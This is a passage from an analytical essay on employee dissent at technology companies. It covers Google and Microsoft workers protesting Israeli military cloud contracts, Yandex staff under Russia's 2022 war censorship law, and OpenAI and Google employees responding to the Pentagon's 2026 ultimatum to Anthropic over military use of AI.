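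The war that began in October 2023 made the objection more urgent, though it did not change the contract. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Google said it had fired 28 people for disrupting work, as Wiessner reported for Reuters. The workers' side counted about 50 people fired or placed on leave, according to FOX 13's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*. The figures are not directly comparable because the second includes people on leave and later dismissals.

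In late April the workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the law on joint action by employees, and asked for their jobs back. NLRB's *Google/Alphabet* (2024), a docket page, lists a June 2024 charge that Google had dismissed or disciplined employees for joint action and had coercive rules. The docket still showed the case as open, with no document except the charge, during a government shutdown when the board was not maintaining its website. Whether the board has acted since is unclear. The entry does not mention Nimbus, so the charge is probably, though not certainly, connected to the sit-ins. The prospect of a slow and uncertain remedy gives little comfort to an employee deciding whether to join a protest.

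A month after the sit-ins, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of its staff, signed an internal letter dated 16 May 2024, according to TIME. They wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", though it linked to reports about Nimbus and about the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and arms makers were using Google Cloud, to end military access to DeepMind's technology, and to create a body to prevent such access in future.

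The signers could cite a promise, as the opponents of Maven had. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that the laboratory's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. But Google had since merged DeepMind with its other AI team and included the laboratory's models in the cloud products it sold to governments. DeepMind's leaders had hoped an ethics board would govern such uses, but the board met only once.

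Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms legally bound its cloud customers. Her first point did not address the complaint, because Google Cloud, not DeepMind, sold to armed forces. Her second relied on terms that the Israeli government had replaced for Nimbus. By August Google had met none of the three demands, and one signer said staff had received "no meaningful response". Some DeepMind employees later turned to a union.

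### Microsoft and the intercepted calls

The campaign at Microsoft started later than the one at Google. Employees who wanted the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military formed a group called No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud service, and circulated a petition. They protested at the company's annual developer conference in May 2024. In October Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr, one of the founders, the day after a vigil on its campus.

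The group then began interrupting executives in public. At the May 2025 conference, an engineer shouted at Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to show "how Microsoft is killing Palestinians", and the company fired him. How many employees agreed with him is unclear. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that about 15,000 current and former employees protested around that conference, but that figure is implausible because it would make the protest nearly as large as Google's worldwide walkout in 2018.

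In May 2025, after a year of protest, Microsoft acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, according to the Associated Press report carried by Fortune. The company said it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the services had been used to target or harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency. The unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people, whereas its own servers could hold those of tens of thousands of suspects.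 Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not determine how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several insisted that the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Another said that officers searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason.

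The unit's commander had met Nadella in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily on a separate area within Azure. Microsoft said Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that it had understood the work to be about cybersecurity. Some employees may have known more. One intelligence source said that nobody was supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the data was, "but you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

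### What Microsoft stopped and what it kept selling

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. Days later, employees and activists set up tents on a plaza at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, and invited executives to negotiate at a table there. TRT World's *Microsoft workers stage protest at headquarters over Israel military contracts* reports that they called on staff to strike until the company ended all its contracts with the Israeli government and military. In late August protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired two employees who had taken part.

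Smith told all staff on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions of a unit in the defence ministry. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* explained that the company's standard terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. Investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as invoices and emails, because the company does not open customers' files in such inquiries. It therefore withdrew the services without having seen what the unit stored. The finding is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement in August that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data.

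The withdrawal was probably the first time since the start of the war that a major American technology company had revoked the Israeli military's access to any product, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026). It was also narrow, as Microsoft still supplies the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. In October 2025 Amnesty International and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025).

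The unit may have kept its archive. According to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*, it moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the first article appeared, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. If so, the recordings went to a company whose contract with Israel forbids it to cut off the unit as Microsoft did.

Microsoft's inquiry continued into 2026 and reached its Israeli subsidiary. The general manager, Alon Haimovich, and several managers in the subsidiary's governance department left in May after an investigation into whether local management had been open with headquarters about the military's use of Azure. Microsoft placed the office under its French subsidiary. Globes reported that the ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of 2026 and that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale. It also reported that defence units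 have already moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as office software.

In June 2026 Microsoft published its final report and promised five improvements, including better review of national security contracts before signing and a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. The second promise addresses a weakness, because an employee with a foreign clearance may learn things that he cannot lawfully tell headquarters. Google accepted this from the start with Nimbus, which provides for a team of cleared Israeli employees to receive information that they may not share with Google.

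Microsoft's staff also gained a channel for reporting, anonymously if they wish, that a product or contract may violate company policy. This makes it safer to raise a concern, but managers still decide what to do about it, and the channel does not cover objections to contracts that comply with the policy.

None of this satisfied the campaign, which protested at the developer conference in June 2026 for the third year running, according to The Arab Daily News' *No Azure for Apartheid* (2026). Later that month a technician who maintained cooling and power at a Microsoft data centre in Italy resigned in an email to thousands of colleagues. Republic World's *Microsoft Worker Quits With Shocking Mass Email* notes that several of his claims are unconfirmed, including that Microsoft itself quietly moved the recordings to Israel before announcing its review. In August, a year after the encampment,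 organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

### Why Microsoft acted and Google did not

The contracts explain much of the difference. Microsoft sold to the defence ministry on standard commercial terms, so once it had evidence of mass surveillance, it could disable the service and say it was enforcing terms the customer had accepted. Google had given up that power in 2021, so an executive persuaded by the protesters would have had to break a contract governed by Israeli law. Google is still responsible for accepting those terms, which its own staff had warned it about. The employees' best opportunity therefore came before the signing, when few of them knew what the contract contained.

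Microsoft's contract allowed it to act, but it did so only after journalists showed it a specific breach. More than a year of protest had preceded the first article, and the cut-off came seven weeks after it. In his letter to staff, Smith thanked the Guardian and said that its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain itself. Nothing similar has happened at Google. The leaks about Nimbus have mostly concerned what the contract permits and have not documented a particular use as fully as the articles on Unit 8200 did.

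IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, concludes that outside journalism and the legal review triggered Microsoft's decision, not criticism or whistle-blowing by staff. This is right about the public protests but separates journalists from employees too sharply. The journalists' investigation relied on leaked internal documents and on 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, so some people inside the company evidently did blow the whistle, though to reporters rather than management. Nobody has shown that they belonged to the campaign or shared its aims.

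The open protests probably had a smaller and less direct effect. They kept the subject in the news and helped to bring about the first review, which Microsoft attributes partly to employees' concerns. That review later became an embarrassment, because executives had publicly said they found no evidence of harm and now had to consider whether employees in Israel had withheld information. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes the repeated disruptions as one of several pressures that no chief executive could ignore, but the Guardian's article forced the deeper inquiry. The encampment and the occupation of Smith's office cannot have caused that inquiry, since Microsoft had already announced it. They may have affected how far the company went in September, but there is no direct evidence either way.

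No Azure for Apartheid told Truthout, in *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech to Spy*, that Haimovich's departure followed "relentless pressure from our campaign". The sequence of events is consistent with that pressure having led to the departure, but also with an ordinary corporate response to a subsidiary that had withheld information from headquarters.

European law gave Microsoft another reason to act. Much of the data was in the Netherlands and some in Ireland, where strict privacy rules apply. In 2022, lawyers at Israel's justice ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead courts to restrict services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Both Globes and IHRB report that the legal exposure alarmed Microsoft. Microsoft has publicly cited only its principles and terms of service, but a company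 has little reason to disclose that it may have broken the law. Nimbus largely removes this risk for Google and Amazon by keeping the data in Israel.

Investors seem to have had the least influence. In July 2025 some 60 shareholders asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. Their shares were worth $80 million, in a company then valued at more than $3 trillion. Shareholders did not vote on a proposal for a report on the company's human rights checks until December, after the cut-off, and they rejected it, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also urged its shareholders to vote against a similar audit.

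After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israeli officers became more eager to store Gaza's phone calls in the cloud because they expected to control the territory for a long time. Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help in locating hostages. It says that it approved some requests and refused others, so it could still turn down a customer at war in the weeks after an attack. However, the emergency was Israel's, and there is no indication that the US government threatened Microsoft over its refusals.

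### Disruption and safety at work

Both companies said they dismissed people for their conduct, not their opinions. Chris Rackow, Google's head of security, told staff after the sit-ins that the protesters had taken over offices, defaced property and made colleagues feel threatened. Pichai added that Google was a business and not a place to disrupt co-workers or fight over politics. Microsoft said the demonstrations at its headquarters had created serious safety concerns. An employer owes a workplace free of intimidation to the rest of its staff, including Israeli and Jewish employees who may feel that a protest is aimed at them. If a company lets one group occupy an executive's office, it will also find it hard to remove the next group, whatever its cause.

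The dismissed Google workers replied, in a complaint quoted by Claims Journal, that the company had punished them for "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest that did not disrupt work. By including "perceived participation", they implied that Google had dismissed some people who had not taken part. The workers also said that the protest concerned their own conditions of employment, which affects whether the law protects it.

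Organisers can also argue that quieter methods had failed, which gave employees a reason to try more disruptive ones. Google did not respond meaningfully to the DeepMind letter, although its signers had disrupted nothing. Microsoft employees complained that the company restricted words such as "Gaza" and "genocide" in internal messages.

That argument helps explain why employees occupied offices, but it is less convincing as a justification. People who take over an office stop someone from working there, even if they are peaceful, so the companies' case against them is reasonably strong. The case is much weaker against Nasr, who had helped to organise a vigil, and against anyone at Google who was only a bystander. At Google, the sit-ins achieved no more than the DeepMind letter, since neither changed the contract. The people who sat in lost their jobs, while TIME reported no dismissals among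 those who signed the letter.

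## Yandex after the invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Yandex, Russia's largest search company, is a good case for studying how the threat of prison changes dissent among technology workers. Russians who publicly criticised the war against Ukraine risked up to 15 years in prison under a law that parliament passed eight days after the invasion began, whereas the protesters at Google and Microsoft risked their jobs. Yandex staff objected to the company's automated news service, which gave millions of readers only the government's version of the war. They were not objecting to a military contract, so this was not security work in the strict sense.

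Yandex also runs taxi, food delivery, map and cloud storage services, and its YandexGPT is among Russia's leading generative AI models, according to El Mostrador's *Cómo es Yandex, el “Google de Rusia, convertido en blanco de ataques* (2026). Its managers therefore had a large business to lose if they defied the state over the news.

### How the home page narrowed to 15 outlets

Yandex.News, launched in 2004, used software to group articles from thousands of sources into topics. The top five headlines appeared above the search box on Yandex's home page. About 20 million people a day saw them there in 2017, according to a company director quoted in *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021).

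Officials from the presidential administration first visited Yandex in 2008, after Russia's war with Georgia. Lev Gershenzon, who once ran Yandex's news service, recalled that they wanted headlines only from approved sources and access to the home page's controls "in the event of war". Managers talked their way out of agreeing, but the officials kept coming back. In 2015, according to *Toxic assets* (Reiter, 2022), they asked for a list of three to five approved sources. Yandex negotiated the number up to 15 and kept the list in reserve.

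A law passed in 2016 brought the list into use by making large news aggregators liable, from January 2017, for false reports from outlets not registered with Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator. This made unregistered outlets too risky for Yandex to show, though the law did not order it to drop them. The BBC's Russian service and Meduza, a Russian news site based in Latvia, disappeared from the home page. In March 2017 more than 60,000 people joined anti-corruption rallies in 82 cities, and the home page hardly mentioned them, according to Meduza's *The right stuff* (2019). Yandex blamed the smaller number of sources.

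The newspaper Novaya Gazeta and the radio station Ekho Moskvy were registered and often cited, but former employees say that the list kept them out of the top headlines. Yandex has said that an algorithm chooses the stories automatically. Daucé and Loveluck tested this by recording the five headlines every two hours in June 2020. All 3,011 entries came from 14 outlets, although Yandex's database held more than 7,000 sources, and the same 14 supplied the headlines until the end of the year. This supports the former employees' account, because an algorithm that favoured busy news agencies would also narrow the range, but probably not to the same 14 outlets for seven months.

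### How staff lived with it

A few people objected early. Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive, reportedly told a journalist he would close the service if the 2016 law passed, but he kept it open after parliament softened the bill. Tatyana Isaeva, who then headed the service, left over the law, saying it had made her job boring. Yandex threatened closure again in 2019, after members of parliament complained about a headline. Later that year it accepted two state-appointed directors and gave a new foundation power to block transactions, according to The Moscow Times' *Turmoil at ‘Russia’s Google’ Amid Sanctions, War and Censorship* (2022).

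Most employees seem to have stopped reading the headlines. Some did not know how Yandex chose the headlines, and one machine-learning specialist discovered the list by accident in 2019. Others saw the officials' visits as a "necessary evil". Tonia Samsonova, who ran Yandex's question-and-answer service, described the usual method of resistance: "If they ask you to do something, you think how not to do it."

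The company tolerated political dissent outside work. Yandex never punished the hundreds of employees whom police detained at rallies against President Vladimir Putin, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia’s tech companies face complicity risks over continued operations in aggressor state*. When Putin visited the office in 2017, Volozh told staff that anyone strongly opposed could stay at home. Before the invasion, employees could have campaigned against the news service at much less risk. One employee told The Bell, a Russian business publication, that calling for the service to close after the invasion was equivalent to calling people out to protest marches, and that "it should have happened earlier" (*How the war divided Arkady Volozh and the Yandex management*).

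### From the invasion to the speech law

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later Samsonova, who was in Brussels, realised that her father in Moscow did not know Russian forces were bombing the country. She asked a major shareholder to get Yandex to show information about the war, and he referred her to senior management. She then phoned a friend in Moscow who could effectively put news on the home page. He asked her not to call again with such ideas, because the conversation was dangerous for him. She resigned, writing that drawing a salary would make her "complicit in a crime".

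On 1 March Gershenzon, by then living in Berlin, published an appeal on Facebook to three named senior managers. He wrote that for six days at least 30 million users had been looking at a home page that showed no war. He pointed out that no Russian law stopped Yandex from including a Novaya Gazeta article in its top stories. Silicon Republic reported the post as a call for former colleagues to quit. Gershenzon later said he had wanted them to change the service or, failing that, shut it down.

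That same day, legislators were drafting a law that would punish "fake" information about the war with up to 15 years in prison, The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Lawmakers Eye 15-Year Prison Terms for ‘Fakes’ About Ukraine Invasion* (2022). Both chambers passed the law on 4 March, and Putin signed it within hours. It added three crimes to the criminal code, according to Richter's *Criminal liability for “false reports” and “harmful calls” expanded* (2022).

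- Publicly spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces carried up to three years in prison. The range rose to five to ten years for people who used their official position, acted in an organised group or had a motive of political hatred, and to 10 to 15 years if the act had "grave consequences".
- "Discrediting" the armed forces, which included calling for their withdrawal, brought a fine of up to 50,000 roubles (about $450) for a first offence. A repeat within a year could mean up to three years in prison.
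- Calling for foreign sanctions against Russia also became an offence.

Human Rights Watch's *Russia Criminalizes Independent War Reporting, Anti-War Protests* (2022) counted at least 60 cases of "discrediting" in the first three days. It also noted that Russia was not using wartime powers. The government denied that it was fighting a war, so it silenced critics with ordinary criminal law, without declaring an emergency.

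For technology workers, the aggravating circumstances matter most. Prosecutors could plausibly have argued that an engineer who put accurate casualty figures on the home page had used an official position, and that colleagues who helped were an organised group. A question at a closed staff meeting might not have counted as "public", but an employee could not be sure how a court would see it or who might report it. Later cases suggest that caution was reasonable. In November 2024 a court sentenced a 68-year-old paediatrician to five years after a patient's mother accused her of making anti-war remarks at an appointment, according to *War censorship laws*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

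### The managers' answer

Soon after Gershenzon's post, employees who had never taken an interest in Yandex.News asked at a weekly meeting for the company to remove it from the home page. Five people who were there told Reiter how executives answered. Elena Bunina, who ran the main Russian company, said that removing the news would bring "10 minutes of glory", after which nothing would have changed except that Yandex would be gone. Tigran Khudaverdyan, the deputy chief executive of Yandex's Dutch parent company and in practice the head of the whole group, said he would not trade everyone's livelihood for that. Andrey Styskin, the head of search, said that Yandex had no moral right to use its services to express its own moral position.

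The fear for the company was realistic. Managers expected investigators, mass inspections and finally nationalisation, and a source close to the presidential administration confirmed that nationalisation was possible. Styskin's appeal to neutrality is less persuasive, because a home page limited to outlets acceptable to the Kremlin was not neutral. Closing the service might have affected what people knew, even if Bunina was right that it would not have affected the war. The average daily audience of Yandex.News rose from 8.9 million in January to 14 million in March. Gershenzon's smaller proposal, to feature one legally registered newspaper, was the easiest to carry out on 1 March. After 4 March, accurate reporting could put both the newspaper and Yandex's staff at risk.

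### Departures in place of protest

Three top executives stepped down within four months, but only Bunina gave the war as her reason. She was on holiday in Cyprus when it began and went to Israel instead of returning. In early April she told colleagues on the internal forum that she could not work in a country "that wages war against its neighbours", as quoted in Capacity Media's *Yandex CEO quits in protest over Russia’s attack on Ukraine*. She had two weeks left in her term, and the company called her departure a personal decision. Khudaverdyan stepped down in March because the European Union had sanctioned him, partly because of Gershenzon's accusation, but he remained in the group that ran the company. Volozh resigned in June, also after sanctions.

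Sergey Zakharov, a senior developer at Yandex's online school, decided to resign after hearing the managers' answers, and moved to Armenia. Ilya Krasilshchik, who ran the grocery delivery service, resigned when the authorities opened a criminal case over his post about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. A Moscow court later sentenced him to eight years in his absence, according to Newsday's *Moscow critic and former publisher sentenced to 8 years*.

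The exact number of others who left is unknown. In spring 2022 one source at Yandex told Reiter that about 5,000 employees, more than a quarter of the total, had gone abroad. A source in the personnel department said 3,000 had, but that many had already come back. In August Bloomberg put the figure at over 10 percent of 19,000 staff, according to Fortune (2022). The company's own count, in its *2022 Annual Report*, shows a much smaller shift.

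| Yandex employees at year end | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In Russia | 17,397 | 19,123 |
| Elsewhere | 607 | 1,727 |
| Total | 18,004 | 20,850 |

These figures are compatible with a large exodus, because they include new recruits and leave out everyone who resigned. They may also count some people working abroad as employed in Russia, since Yandex said it did not monitor where its staff worked. The table does show that the company replaced its losses. The number of people in product development rose from 9,192 to 10,708 in the same year.

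In Hirschman's terms, the speech law made voice (objecting openly) extremely risky, while exit (leaving) remained fairly easy for engineers whose skills were in demand abroad and whose employer had allowed remote work since the pandemic. People who objected strongly therefore had good reason to leave, and each departure left fewer colleagues to raise the matter inside the company. Nearly everyone who criticised Yandex under their own name did so from another country. In the United States or Britain, where objectors may lose their jobs but have some legal protection, more of them could have stayed to argue.

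Many of the employees who moved abroad kept working for Yandex. An engineer who maintained its software from Yerevan was safer from arrest and could speak more freely, but the company still benefited from her work. In December 2022 Russia's digital development minister told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were living abroad and that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Minister* (2022)). He had an interest in reassuring his audience, but his account is consistent with Yandex's relocation groups, where thousands of employees exchanged advice on flats and schools.

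### Those who stayed

Some employees stayed at Yandex for financial reasons. About 60 percent of employees took part in a share scheme, but trading in the shares had stopped in the United States. Yandex paid cash in place of shares to those who stayed, and one employee said he would lose everything if he left. Senior managers could be waiting for several hundred thousand dollars.

Khudaverdyan had briefly left Russia and then returned. Acquaintances told The Bell he thought the company would fall apart without him, and that many people depended on its services and wages. Some employees felt their own department did no harm. Others were tired of the subject, and one said most of his colleagues wrote code and dreamed of being left alone. Three of Reiter's sources called themselves hostages. Samsonova rejected that description and argued that it is always possible to do something "up to the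 point where they shoot you". However, she had resigned while in Brussels, and her friend in Moscow faced a different risk.

The evidence about these employees is limited. Reiter interviewed 20 current employees, but only three were still in Russia. Fichter and Ruslyannikow, in *Yandex*, spoke to more than a dozen current and former staff and withheld most names because of the risk of prison. People willing to talk to exiled or foreign journalists were probably more critical than the rest. There was no petition from which to count opponents, and employees who said nothing may have supported the war, opposed it or tried not to think about it. Departures aren't a reliable measure of opposition either, since people also left because they feared conscription or because sanctions had damaged their prospects.

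### The sale, the mobilisation and the split

Managers believed they could not close the news service but could sell it. They sold it to VK, a social media group that the state effectively controlled. VK's chief executive was the son of Sergey Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official who, according to Reiter's sources, oversaw the news on Yandex. Yandex announced the sale of the news service and its blogging platform, Zen, in April 2022 and completed it on 12 September. It acquired a food delivery business as part of the deal. Employees who stayed with the two services were to get a bonus of three months' pay.

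Yandex says talks about a sale began in late 2021, while sources close to both companies say nobody discussed one before the war. Gershenzon's post and the questions from staff probably added to the pressure, but managers also feared sanctions and were tired of official demands to remove opposition blogs from Zen. The objectors had wanted Yandex to stop distributing propaganda, and it eventually gave up the service, but readers then got the same kind of news from an owner even closer to the Kremlin. Project Maven likewise continued with other suppliers after Google left.

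Later in September Russia began calling up reservists, which gave men of military age a reason to leave that was unrelated to the news. Yandex (2022) told shareholders that the full implications were not yet clear, and it listed the mobilisation as a staffing risk in its annual report. Neither document gives the number of employees who left because of it. Yandex's revenue in that quarter was 45.8 percent higher than a year earlier.

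In November the board began planning to split the company. Its Dutch parent would sell the Russian businesses and keep the international parts of a few other businesses, including self-driving cars and cloud computing. Volozh, who had lived in Israel for years, kept silent about the war until August 2023, when he called the invasion "barbaric" and said there had been "reasons to stay silent" (BBC's *Yandex founder slams Russia's 'barbaric' war in Ukraine*). The Moscow Times (2023) reported that a Russian state commission then cut a payment due to the parent from $250 million to between $70 million and $80 million. If that is right, criticism could cost the company money even when it came from someone who had resigned and lived abroad. In 2024 the parent agreed to sell the Russian business for about $5 billion, well below its market value.

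The Russian company has continued to grow. Its revenue for July to September 2026 rose 12 percent from a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Yandex withdraws 2026 forecast after strikes on data centers*. In October, Ukrainian drone strikes on its data centres disrupted taxis, maps, banking and some government services. Yandex had reported no comparable interruption after the 2022 departures.

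## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic and the response of OpenAI's staff, 2026

In February 2026 the US government told Anthropic to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, and warned that it might otherwise compel the company to do so or shut it out of defence work. This threat was against a company, whereas Russia's speech law threatened individual Yandex employees with prison. Anthropic's management refused the demand, so its employees did not have to push it to do so. The open dissent came from employees of its competitors, especially OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

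### The ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But the terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or alter a model after delivering it.

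In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be used in such warfare.

The dispute came to a head early in 2026.

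- **9 January:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which it buys AI services.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.
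- **26 February:** Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- **27 February:** At 3:47 p.m. President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its agreement that night.
- **28 February:** The United States began bombing Iran.
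- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation.

Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. An order under the Defense Production Act, whose reach here is disputed, would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Officials also kept negotiating, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote to Amodei in an email about draft contract language that "we are very close here".

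The military went on using Claude in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the changeover, so this did not breach his order, but it suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI, which were both negotiating with the Pentagon about classified work, signed an open letter. The signers urged their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. That strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted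 in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

The organisers worked for neither company. They verified that signers were current employees but let them withhold their names, and about half did so, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Not knowing how many others agreed with them had held back the German socialists of 1914 and the Chicago scientists of 1945, but in 2026 employees could see the number of signers grow and add themselves without telling a manager.

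*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), a blog post by mr-branding, gives the best dated breakdown of the counts by company. Its figures are consistent with the press counts before and after it. The last count comes from *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | more than 160 | more than 40 | Axios |
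| 27 February | almost 400 | more than 50 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | mr-branding |
| 10 March | nearly 900 in total | | Nolan |

On 28 February the signers made up about 1 percent or slightly more of OpenAI's staff of fewer than 10,000, and 0.3 percent of the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company. A much larger share of Google's staff signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, but over about two months. More than 100 AI employees at Google wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same red lines, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes a letter in which other technology workers also asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to be open about their contracts with immigration agencies.

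At first the letter's demand looked achievable. On 27 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and told CNBC that he did not think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. By that night he had an agreement with the Pentagon. The letter had shown employees where their peers stood, but the Pentagon was negotiating with executives, who were competing for its business and had made no promises to one another. Google later accepted an "any lawful use" clause as well.

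### OpenAI's staff and the agreement

Altman told employees about a potential agreement at a staff meeting on the afternoon of 27 February, just after Trump's order. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), he said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning the technical and human controls between a model and its users, and would not force the company to make a model comply if it refused a task. He also said officials were willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. He announced the agreement a few hours later, which left employees almost no time to influence it.

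OpenAI argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its terms contained more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, with its own automated checks and security-cleared employees involved, whereas other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. This is a reasonable point, since Anthropic's limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. OpenAI added that it wanted to calm the conflict, had asked the government to offer every developer the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

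Some employees objected publicly. In a post on X that had almost half a million views, the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin said that in his opinion the agreement had not been worth making (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Others wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. This was a modest demand, because it would have let employees check assurances they otherwise had to take on trust while leaving the decision with management. Some ChatGPT users also objected, cancelling their accounts and switching to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported.

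On 2 March Altman published a message he had originally written for staff. He announced new limits on surveillance and admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed". He said he had been trying to avoid a worse outcome, but that the agreement "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the agreement's first version had left legitimate questions about new ways AI could enable lawful surveillance. He thought the update addressed them, but added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies, according to TechRadar.

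OpenAI changed its terms within three days, while Google took about three months to drop Maven after most of its staff learned of it. Criticism from OpenAI's staff probably contributed, but the company was also losing customers at the time, and nobody has separated the two effects. The Pentagon also had good reason to agree, because it needed a replacement for Anthropic, which it had just banned. Goldman describes Anthropic as the only large commercial developer with models approved for use there. Anthropic had reportedly insisted on similar guarantees about surveillance, which was one of the main obstacles in its talks, so the Pentagon may have given OpenAI in a weekend part of what it had refused Anthropic for months.

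In early March Altman told staff that operational decisions about the military's use of the models belonged to the government. Employees might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but they did not get to weigh in. This was consistent with OpenAI's red lines, which rule out kinds of use, not particular operations. Amodei had likewise said that Anthropic never objected to particular operations. But better terms on domestic surveillance did nothing to address the objections of an employee who opposed the war with Iran.

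Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the agreement a few days after the amendment. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman had already conceded that the company had moved too fast, but he had not reopened the question of weapons. Nolan had reported no other resignations over the dispute by 10 March.

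### What the amendment changed

OpenAI published extracts from the contract, though not the whole text.

| Subject | Original terms | After the amendment of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" the laws listed | The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
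| Data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The limit covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with such data |
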